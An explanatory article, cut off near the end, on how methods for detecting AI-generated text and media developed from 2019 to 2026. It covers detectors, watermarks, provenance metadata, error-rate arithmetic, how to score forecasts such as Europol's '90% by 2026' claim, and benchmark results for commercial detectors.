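# How predictions about detecting AI-generated content turned out, 2019 to 2026

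## What detection means and how its success is measured

Detecting AI-generated content means working out whether a text, image, sound recording or video came wholly or partly from a generative AI model. Teachers check essays and editors check manuscripts. Newsrooms and courts check for deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that pass for records of a real person or event. Unaided readers do badly at the task. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment in which people did only slightly better than chance at detecting text from that year's language models.

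Since then, researchers, AI companies, sellers of detection software and governments have made many predictions about whether technology could do better. Most concern one of three methods: a detector that looks for traces, a watermark added when the content is made, or a signed record attached to the file. The methods rely on different evidence, and success with one is little indication that the others will work.

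### Three ways to identify AI content

A detector is a program that estimates whether content is AI-generated from the content alone. A text detector, which many papers call a classifier, computes a score from traces such as how predictable each word is to a language model, or how often certain stock phrases appear. Its great advantage is that anyone can run it without cooperation on the output of any generator (the AI model that produced the content), including one whose maker doesn't mark its output. But the score only supports a claim that the text resembles AI output. Models tend to write predictable prose, but so do some people working in a second language or in a technical genre. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of the problem, lays out the steps from a score to an accusation: the text resembles AI output, so an AI produced it, so this student used AI,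 so the student broke a rule. Each step needs further evidence or assumptions, and a detector can help with the first two at most.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that enters the content during generation and that someone with the right key can read. In text, the signal lies in choices between words that would serve equally well. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, the key for its Claude models gives no information about text from another company's model, and a missing signal does not show that a person wrote the text. A match also does not distinguish a passage that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas are someone else's, while a light proofread may change too few words to register. The watermark is easier to detect in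 longer texts because every free choice of words adds evidence. Computer code and factual sentences offer fewer such choices because often only one continuation is right.

Provenance metadata is a signed record, usually in an open format called C2PA, that describes how a file was made and is attached to the file without changing its content. A reader can check the cryptographic signature to confirm who issued the record and whether anyone has tampered with it. Camera makers use the same format, so this method, unlike the other two, can also support a claim that a picture came from a camera. But a valid signature does not make the recorded history true or complete, as Schnell points out, and the record is easily lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists screenshots, re-saving and format conversion among the ways this happens. Plain text pasted into a chat or a web page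 cannot carry such a record.

Because of these gaps, regulators have wanted the methods used together. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to the EU's marking rules, holds that no single marking technique is good enough for most media, so it asks for both a watermark and signed metadata on images, audio and video. For plain text it accepts a watermark alone, and it exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Detectors are optional under the Code, whose drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the legal standard. Companies may also keep a searchable log of what their models produced, but only as a supplement.

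### Counting the errors

A detector gives each document a score, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the detector starts to flag documents as AI-generated. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 written by AI and 900 by students. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of a detector whose scores for the two groups overlap.

| Threshold | AI essays flagged (of 100) | Human essays flagged (of 900) | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
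|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 90 | 95% | 10% | 51% | 90.5% |
| Middle | 80 | 9 | 80% | 1% | 90% | 97.1% |
| High | 50 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 98% | 94.9% |

The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, which at the middle threshold is 80 out of 100. Research papers also call it the true positive rate, or recall. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the detector wrongly flags, here 9 out of 900. The two rates have different denominators, and neither determines the other.

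Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the university goes from the middle setting to the low one, it catches 15 more AI essays but wrongly flags 81 more students. If it goes to the high setting instead, it clears eight of the nine wrongly flagged students but misses 30 more AI essays. A program that flags every essay has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate quoted without its false positive rate is nearly worthless as evidence.

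The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of texts for testing detectors, contrasts two users. A developer who wants to keep AI text out of training data may accept losing some human documents, while a plagiarism checker such as Turnitin has reason to keep false positives low. Many researchers now fix the false positive rate at 1% and report the detection rate at that point. *AEyeDE* (2026), which proposes a new text detector, follows this convention and chooses the threshold on one set of documents before measuring on another. Tuning the threshold on the test documents makes a detector look more accurate than it is.

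Other studies avoid choosing. They slide the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plot the detection rate against the false positive rate, and report the area under the curve, known as AUROC. The number has a plain meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen AI item gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human item. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. (A value below 0.5 means that the scores tend to run the wrong way round.)

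AUROC is useful for comparing scoring methods, but it covers many thresholds that no school or court would tolerate. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), which introduces a harder test for text detectors, criticises AUROC for weighting the whole curve equally and proposes a version in which the weight has halved at a false positive rate of 5%. A fairly small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in detections at a low false positive rate. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested a detector called FastDetectGPT at a false positive rate of 1%. On unaltered AI text, it had an AUROC of 0.990 and detected 91.2% of the texts. On human texts that an AI had rewritten, its AUROC was 0.874 and it flagged 30.8%.

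### Why "99% accurate" is not yet a claim

The base rate is the share of AI-made items among everything checked, and it affects how likely a flag is to be right. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-made, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flag is right about 16% of the time. If half the essays are AI-made, the same detector flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and a flag is right 95% of the time.

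Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, blends the two error rates in proportions that the base rate sets:

accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

At the high threshold in the table, the detector misses half of all AI essays. If 10 of 1,000 essays are from an AI, it catches five and wrongly flags about one student, for an accuracy of 99.4%. A program that called every essay human would catch none of the 10 and still be 99% accurate. If 500 of the 1,000 essays are from an AI, the detector misses 250 and its accuracy is 75%.

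The exception is a detector that makes both kinds of error at the same rate, because its accuracy is the same whatever the share of AI essays. A seller who calls a detector "99% accurate" might mean that it flags 99% of AI essays and 1% of human ones. Even then, the buyer needs the base rate to know how likely a flag is to be right. If one essay in a hundred is AI-generated, this detector flags as many human essays as AI ones, so a flagged essay has only a 50% chance of being AI-generated.

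Readers can similarly misread a detector's score. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" could be the probability that an AI wrote the essay, but it could equally be a rescaled model score, a percentile within some reference collection, or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. To treat the score as a probability, a reader would have to know what share of AI text the vendor assumed when calibrating it, and whether the share in their own classroom is similar.

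### What happened to the content before the test

Error rates also depend on whether content has been edited before it reaches the detector. The simplest case is unedited output from an ordinary prompt. The conventional benchmark for text detectors compares this output with human writing, and detectors usually score best on it.

People often alter content in ordinary use without trying to hide anything. They crop and compress pictures, record sound from a loudspeaker, translate a paragraph or ask a chatbot to polish a draft. Under the European Commission's Code, marks should survive typical processing of this sort, including screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning.

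Perrone and Romano built their benchmark to measure how rewriting by an AI model, a common change, affects text detectors. They took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and general web writing) and had four openly available models write a fresh text on the same topic, rewrite the human text, and rewrite their own fresh text. The rewriting instructions asked for the same meaning in fluent new wording and did not mention detection. With false positives held at 1%, the two strongest detectors flagged 91.2% and 93.5% of the fresh AI texts, 78.3% and 83.0% of the AI texts that a model had rewritten from its own work, and 30.8% and 15.1% of the human texts that a model had rewritten. The models altered the human texts more heavily than their own, so Perrone and Romano do not attribute the whole gap between the two kinds of rewritten text to who wrote the original.

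The low figures raise the question of whether flagging such a text would be correct. Some rules allow students to have an AI rephrase essays they have written, while others forbid it. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, found that test collections use incompatible definitions of AI-generated text, which are often unstated. One common approach is to label a whole document as AI-made once the AI's share of the words reaches a set limit. An essay with 40% AI wording then counts as AI-made if the limit is 25% and human-made if it is 50%. Flagging it would raise the detection rate in a study using the 25% limit, but the false positive rate in a study using the 50% limit.

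The remaining condition is content that someone has changed to avoid detection. The change may be an ordinary one, such as paraphrasing, but a person with this aim can choose changes for their effect on the detector, and may be able to check the result and try again. How far the detection rate falls depends on that person's skill, patience and access to the detector, so no single figure describes it. Dycke and colleagues therefore include the assumed adversary in their definition of the task. Someone can also copy watermarks or metadata onto a person's own work, which could make it pass for a machine's. The European Commission's Code tells companies to test for this copying as well as for the removal of marks.

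### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, a text generator, and begins to release it in stages.
- **June 2019:** Researchers present GLTR, an early tool that shows how predictable each word of a text is.
- **February 2021:** Adobe, Microsoft and several partners found C2PA, the coalition behind the metadata format.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023:** OpenAI offers the public a free text classifier.
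- **March 2023:** Sadasivan and colleagues publish an argument that reliable text detection is impossible.
- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House that include marking AI-made audio and images.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- **October 2024:** Google DeepMind publishes its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*.
- **September 2025:** Work on the EU's marking code begins, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page.
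- **10 June 2026:** The Commission publishes the final Code.
- **July 2026:** Anthropic and several other major AI companies sign it.
- **2 August 2026:** The EU duty to mark AI-generated content takes effect for newly launched systems.
- **2 December 2026:** The grace period for systems already on the market ends; Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) sets out its terms.

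## How to turn a claim about detection into one that can be scored

Public statements about detection rarely mention editing, passage length or the false positive rate, so a scorer has to work out what a statement meant before judging whether it came true. Scoring takes five steps: finding the original wording and date, sorting the statement by type, filling in what it leaves open, naming the evidence that would settle it, and giving it one of four grades.

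### From statement to grade

The original wording matters because people who repeat a statement tend to shorten it, often dropping its qualifications. The date shows which generators the speaker could have had in mind and what deadline a phrase such as "within five years" sets.

Statements about detection fall into five types, which need different evidence.

| Type | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
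|---|---|---|
| Performance figure | This detector is 99% accurate | An outside test that reports both error rates |
| Directional forecast | Better models will be harder to detect | The same test on older and newer models |
| Impossibility claim | No detector can reliably identify AI text | A detector that works under the conditions the claim covers would refute it |
| Adoption forecast | AI companies will watermark their output | A count of the companies that do so by the deadline |
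| Forecast of volume | 90% of online content will be AI-generated by 2026 | A random sample of the content and a definition of "AI-generated" |

Sorting claims by type prevents some common mistakes. One good test is enough to check a performance figure, but showing whether detection is getting harder requires a comparison over time. Poor results from every detector on sale wouldn't prove that detection is impossible, since someone might build a better one.

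The next step is to fill in what the claim leaves open. A forecast from early 2023 that AI text would soon be undetectable doesn't specify which model writes the text, how long the passages are, whether anyone edits them, how many false accusations the detector may make, or what "soon" means. One scorable version would be that by the end of 2025, no detector on public sale will flag more than half of unedited 300-word English passages from the most widely used chatbot while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human ones. These choices can decide whether the forecast is graded right or wrong. In Perrone and Romano's tests, FastDetectGPT did much worse on human texts rewritten by AI than on fresh AI text, so its results would count against the forecast on fresh text and in its favour on rewritten text.

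The fairest reading of an ambiguous claim is the one the speaker's audience would most likely have understood at the time. If two readings are equally natural, the scorer should grade both. It helps to write down the reading, and the result that would count as failure, before looking up evidence, because it is easy to find a reading that fits a known outcome.

A statement *held* if the evidence supports it in all the cases it covers. It *held under stated conditions* if it is right for only some of those cases, such as long unedited English passages, and the scorer then has to list the conditions. It *failed* if the evidence contradicts a fair reading of it. It *cannot be scored* if its wording is compatible with every outcome, or if nobody has made the measurement that would settle it, though a later measurement could make the second kind scorable.

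### Where the 90% forecast came from

The forecast that 90% of online content might be AI-generated by 2026 is usually attributed to Europol, the EU's police agency. It appears in *Facing reality?* (2022), Europol's report on deepfakes. eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology* gives the publication date as 28 April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT. Europol attributes the figure to unnamed experts, in whose view synthetic media "may" make up "as much as 90%" of what is online by 2026. The report defines synthetic media as media that AI has generated or manipulated, which is broad enough to include a photo that a phone has automatically retouched. Its footnote for the number cites *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick, and the report gives no calculation.

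The figure later appeared in the New York Times, and Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traced it back through Europol to Schick's book. Schick attributes it to Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-generated video. He believed that, possibly within three to five years, AI could be generating "up to 90 per cent of all video content". The book came out in August 2020, so the five years ended in August 2025 at the latest. Europol attributed the forecast to "experts" instead of one executive, applied it to all online content instead of just video, and gave the deadline as 2026.

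Other versions have circulated alongside Europol's. In an April 2021 interview, published as *#96* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Schick gave the forecast as up to 90% of audiovisual content online by the end of the decade. Schick called it "a really punchy stat" and again credited "some experts". Riva Media's speaker biography, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives the book's prediction as over 90% of online content by 2030. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025), who made the forecast, recalled predicting that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025.

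Journalists mostly repeated Europol's number and date but dropped the hedges. The headline of Maggie Harrison's article, *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026*, changed "may be" to "will be", although the article itself quoted Europol correctly. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that Europol had estimated that 90% of online content "would be generated by AI by 2026".

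### What share of the web is AI text?

No one has measured the AI share of all online content, but several groups have estimated it for text on public web pages, all using detectors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English-language websites from the Internet Archive and, according to The Decoder, found about 35% to be wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, counted new English-language articles and found that the share that is mainly AI-generated has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

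Two other studies sampled the whole web at a given moment, including old pages. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes regular snapshots of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, checked 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checked 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 2019 to August 2026.

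| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
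| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |

Much of the variation in estimates comes from what each group counted. New material contains a higher share of AI text than the web as a whole, because many existing pages are older than ChatGPT. The AI share of all pages can also keep rising after the share of new articles has levelled off, because each month's additions replace or dilute older human writing. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

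The AI share of pages is also different from the AI share of what people read. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 11.6% on the domains that other important sites link to most, and at 27.5% on the least connected ones, which include many small businesses and personal sites. It was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu.

The difference between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is harder to explain. Both groups used the same openly available detector, Open Pangram, on the same archive, one month apart, but they set different thresholds. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and corrected for the detector's errors, while the Pew figure is the plain share of pages flagged. Neither study shows how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

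### Correcting a measured share for detector error

A detector's flags include AI pages that it caught and human pages that it flagged by mistake. If p is the true share of AI pages, the share that the detector flags is:

p_measured = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Solving for p gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (p_measured − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

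To use it, a researcher needs both error rates for the kind of page being studied. Visokay and colleagues got the false positive rate from pages archived before 2022, when almost no web text was AI-generated, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from those years, although they had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. As a check, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, while Open Pangram had flagged 1,593.

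Measuring the detection rate required text known to be AI-generated, so the test used benchmark collections. Open Pangram caught 72.5% of the fully AI-generated English texts in them, excluding one collection that resembled its training data. With that collection included, it caught 89.9%.

Suppose that a detector with a detection rate of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 4.5% flags 27% of a set of pages. The true share is then (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.225 / 0.68, or about 33%. It is higher than the flagged share because the AI pages that the detector missed outnumber the human pages that it wrongly flagged. Other values give other answers:

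| Share flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 33.1% |
| 27% | 89.9% | 4.5% | 26.3% |
| 27% | 72.5% | 1% | 36.4% |
| 5% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 0.7% |

In the last row nearly all the flags are mistakes, so uncorrected figures from before ChatGPT can suggest AI text that wasn't there. The Pew Research Center warns of this in its methodology for its own results, in which Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022. The formula can also show that an error rate is wrong. Open Pangram's false positive rate was 28.5% on old pages that mix English with another language. If it flagged only 27% of such pages today, the corrected share would be below zero, so the old false positive rate could no longer be right.

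Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page and a second detector for pages containing English. Their estimate of about 24% has a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which is probably too narrow. The second detector was hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. For pages with no English, they had only one benchmark of AI text, written by models from around 2023, and Open Pangram caught 36.3% of it. If it catches a larger share of the AI text on current pages, the true share of AI text outside English is lower than their estimate of 17.0%.

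The correction lowers Graphite's result only from 49.9% to 49.6%, because its three detectors had an average false positive rate of 1.7% and an average detection rate of 98.9% in Graphite's own tests. But the AI articles in those tests came straight from a model, and none had been rewritten by a person. If the detectors caught only 80% of the AI articles on the web, the true share would be about 62%.

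The same arithmetic gives the miss rate each detector would need for the true share to be 90%. Graphite's detector would have to miss about 45% of AI articles. A detector that flagged 27% of English pages, with a 4.5% false positive rate, would have to miss about 70% of AI pages. Open Pangram missed at most 34% of AI-involved texts in any of the English benchmarks outside its training data.

### Grading the 90% forecast

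Europol's sentence cannot be scored because "as much as 90%" sets only an upper limit, and "may" makes even that limit only a possibility. Riparbelli's original forecast has the same hedges, and it is about video, which none of these studies measured.

The press version, that 90% of online content will be AI-generated by 2026, can be scored if "online content" means text on public web pages. It failed by that measure, because the AI-generated share was about 24% in August 2026 and will be about 27% at the end of the year at the recent rate of growth. Even among new articles, the category most favorable to the forecast, the share is about half. It cannot be scored for online content as a whole, because Common Crawl does not cover pages behind logins or posts inside apps, and nobody has a comparable sample of images and video.

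### How scoring goes wrong

People who scored the forecast without defining what would count as correct reached different verdicts. A 2025 blog post, *EU predicts AI supremacy online in 2026*, called it "remarkably prescient" because Graphite had found that just over half of new articles were AI-generated. *Half of new online articles written by AI, research shows*, in The Brussels Times, cited the same finding as a reason to think the change was not happening that fast. The Norwegian fact-checkers at Faktisk had already rated the claim "not verifiable" in May 2024, according to the fact-check database CIMPLE Explorer.

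Hedged wording makes this worse, because a forecaster can claim success if the number turns out high and deny failure if it turns out low. Reason joked that Riparbelli's forecast had technically come true, since the AI share of online video was between 0 and 90%. A scorer should give such a statement neither a pass nor a fail. Press paraphrases can drop the hedge, so someone who scores the headline may blame Europol for a certainty it never expressed. A scorer can fairly fail the headline, but should attribute the failure to whoever wrote it.

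Scoring also depends on which models a claim covers. A detection rate that a company published in 2023 describes the generators of 2023, and a test on the models of 2026 could give a much lower figure without making the original untrue. The scorer should therefore test a dated performance figure against the models of its time and record results on newer models separately. A promise that a detector will keep up with future models should be tested on those newer models. Forecasters can also repeat a prediction with a later date. In 2025, Riparbelli wrote that it was hard to measure where things stood but that "we'll get close to that in the coming years". The scorer should count that as a new forecast and keep the old one's original deadline.

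The last problem is that people remember striking predictions and forget dull ones. A forecast in 2020 that a quarter of web pages would contain AI text by 2026 would have been nearly right, but it would have drawn little attention. A record of famous predictions will therefore contain too many extreme ones, and it is weak evidence of how well researchers or companies forecast in general. It is better to choose a list of sources first, such as the detector companies' product pages or the papers from one conference, and then score every testable statement in them.

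## The forecast that better models would be harder to detect

In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, together with a detector for the model's output. The detector caught about 95% of that output, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. It recommended combining the detector with metadata, human judgment and public education. OpenAI also called detection from content "a long-term challenge" and expected "that detection will be more challenging with increased model size".

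By 2026 commercial detectors caught nearly all unedited text from the leading chatbots, so the forecast that larger models would be harder to detect was wrong as most readers would have understood it. It had looked right for several years, though, and it still holds for some kinds of models and detectors.

### What researchers expected in 2019

The evidence for the forecast is in a companion report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which describes tests of detectors on GPT-2's four sizes. These range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). A simple detector based on counts of words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

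The 95% detector was a neural network called RoBERTa, which OpenAI trained further to tell GPT-2's text from human web pages. Its accuracy depended on which GPT-2 model supplied the training examples:

| Training text came from | Accuracy on the smallest GPT-2 | Accuracy on the largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| Largest GPT-2 | 96.9% | 96.0% |

Text from the largest GPT-2 model was much harder to detect than text from smaller ones, but training the detector on it removed almost all of the difference. The method of choosing words affected detection even more than model size did. A detector trained on text in which GPT-2 chose each word from its 40 most likely candidates was 99% accurate on text of that kind, but no better than chance when the same model chose words without that limit.

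Solaiman and colleagues inferred that larger models' text "will become more difficult to detect", and they expected people to find it harder to detect too. They argued that at the limit of progress AI text would match the distribution of human text, so methods based on content alone would not be enough. They were more cautious about the near future, foreseeing a possible "cat and mouse game" and drawing no strong conclusion about automated detectors. Their chapter on future trends contains no forecast about detection.

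A simple calculation supports the judgment that 95% accuracy was too low. OpenAI tested the detector on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts. If both kinds of error were equally common, it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts and missed 5% of the GPT-2 texts. Schnell's example uses the same error rates, and only about 16% of flags are right when 1% of the essays are AI-made.

Six months before OpenAI's announcement, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, had come to a more hopeful view. They built Grover, a model that writes news articles, and found that the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. After training on 5,000 of these articles, a detector made from the largest Grover told them from real news with 92% accuracy. The best detector built from any other model reached 73%. Zellers and colleagues also paired detectors and generators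 of different sizes:

| Size of the Grover detector | 124M generator | 355M generator | 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| 355M | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| 1.5B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |

Accuracy falls along each row as the generator grows, as OpenAI expected. But it stays between 90% and 92% when the detector is as large as the generator. On these figures, defenders do not lose accuracy if their detectors grow as fast as the generators.

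Zellers and colleagues traced the clues to a dilemma in how models generate text. A model learns from human text but has to continue from its own words, so its writing increasingly drifts away from human language. Developers limit the drift by discarding the least likely words at each step, but people sometimes use unlikely words. If the model chooses only from the most likely words that together have probability p at each step, the chance that a human text of n words uses only such words is pⁿ. For p = 0.96 and 100 words, that is less than 2%. A detector built from the same model can estimate where the cutoff is and detect that the unlikely words are missing. Zellers and colleagues suggested that this was why Grover was the best detector of its own text.

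OpenAI's results partly contradicted them. A detector built from RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's text better than a detector of the same size built from GPT-2 itself.

A third group, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), used word predictability to help human readers detect generated text. Their tool, *GLTR*, has a language model rank all the possible next words at each point in a text, then colours the actual word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple if it ranks lower. GPT-2's text comes out almost all green and yellow. In their test, words from outside the top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in human texts as in generated ones. With the colours, 35 students' accuracy at detecting generated text rose from 54% to 72%.

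The tool relies on the generator favouring likely words and on the tool's own model being able to predict them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* (2019) described the blogger Janelle Shane's tests of the tool on other language models, including one trained on Amazon reviews and another on Dungeons & Dragons biographies. The tool failed to predict many of their words, so their text looked human.

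### Why the forecast looked right for several years

By 2023 there were much larger models to test. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, had three models continue passages from Wikipedia and ran several detectors on the results, with false positives held at 1%. These are some of the detection rates for text that nobody had altered:

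| Detector | GPT-2 (1.5B) | OPT (13B) | GPT-3.5 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 21.6% | 11.3% | 30.0% |

DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks whether a language model assigns the original a higher probability than the altered versions, as it usually does with AI text. In Krishna and colleagues' second task, answering questions at length, DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 74.9% on GPT-2 to 29.8% on OPT. Apart from watermark readers, every existing detector they tested missed more than half of the text from each of the two larger models. They also proposed a method that searches a stored log of a model's past output for a match. It detected all the unaltered text, but it works only for a provider that keeps such a log.

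These results fit OpenAI's forecast, but they are a poor test of how model size affects detection. The three models come from different families, and only GPT-3.5 had been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's classifier also did better on text from GPT-3.5 than on text from OPT, a model less than a tenth as large.

A year later, Emi and Spero (2024) reported a similar decline in two competitors of their commercial detector, Pangram. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, they found that GPTZero and Originality.ai did far worse on GPT-4 than on weaker models. At a false positive rate of 1%, Pangram caught more than 97% of the text from every model they tried. They predicted that only Pangram would "continue to hold performance even as LLMs become more capable".

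The pattern was still visible in early 2025. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected articles from American newspapers and magazines and had AI models write counterparts under the same titles. GPTZero caught all 30 articles by GPT-4o and 29 of 30 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 23 of 30 by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Pangram caught all 90 articles.

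### People as detectors

Russell and colleagues mainly studied human readers. Four people who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used chatbots for writing or editing flagged 93% of the same AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Across the study's 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once, on an article by o1-pro. Two of the five experiments used AI text that the researchers had altered to be harder to recognise.

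The experienced readers looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, whereas the inexperienced readers assumed the opposite. When the AI text came from o1-pro, the experienced readers paid more attention to signs of a human author, such as a reporter repeating "says" where a chatbot would vary the verb.

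The result does not show that every heavy user has this skill, because the researchers first found one reader with an almost perfect score and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. One of the five caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, after relying too much on informal language as a sign of human writing. A panel protects against such lapses but is expensive, since the researchers paid each reader $2 per article.

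### Epoch AI's test of June 2026

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on text from newer models and on a harder kind of text. The human-written half was 495 passages of about 500 words each, by 99 people who write blogs, fiction or scientific papers. The passages all date from before 2022, so AI is very unlikely to have written any of them.

The AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every author, each model read five of the author's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject of its choice. It then wrote a second piece on that subject from a short, plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages on the same subjects. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors would classify the prose itself.

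Epoch AI used each detector's own verdict at its default setting. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a passage "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted that label as a miss because an AI had written the whole passage.

| Errors | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero (May 2026 model) | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
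| Imitations missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Imitations missed: fiction (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitations missed: blogs (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitations missed: scientific (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors missed at most 1% of the plain passages but 10% to 18% of the imitations. All three had the most trouble with imitations of scientific prose. The topic alone cannot explain this, because they caught nearly every plain passage on the same subjects. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations and GPTZero missed 12, while Originality.ai had the most trouble with GPT-5.5, missing 13 of 33.

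Zero misses out of 297 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%, and groups of 33 are too small to rank the models reliably. If "Mixed" counted as a detection, Pangram would have missed only about 6% of the imitations and GPTZero about 9%. Epoch AI tested only one passage length and one way of making AI text harder to detect, so the results provide little evidence about short messages or drafts that a person has rewritten.

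Even so, GPTZero detected only 7% of GPT-3.5's text in the 2023 Wikipedia test by Krishna and colleagues, and three years later it detected 295 of 297 plain passages from much better models. The two studies used different passages, prompts and thresholds, but these differences are too small to plausibly explain the gap.

### Chat training gives models recognisable habits

Epoch AI measured how well the detectors did but did not test why. One likely reason is that chatbots are trained in a way that makes their prose easier to recognise. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, then train it on sample answers and on feedback about which answers people prefer.

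Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, compared models before and after this training. They gave a base model, Llama-3-8B, the first sentence of a human-written passage and let it continue. The average probability that a person had written the continuation was 96.7% according to GPTZero and 98.8% according to Pangram. For the chat version of the same model, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. The two versions are the same size, so size cannot explain the gap. The gap was similar in a second family of models, Qwen3.

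Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, followed one model, Llama-7B, through the stages of training. On general instructions, detection improved at every stage:

| Detector and task | Base model (AUROC) | After sample answers | After human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT, instructions | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GPTZero, instructions | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
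| FastDetectGPT, technical questions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GPTZero, technical questions | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

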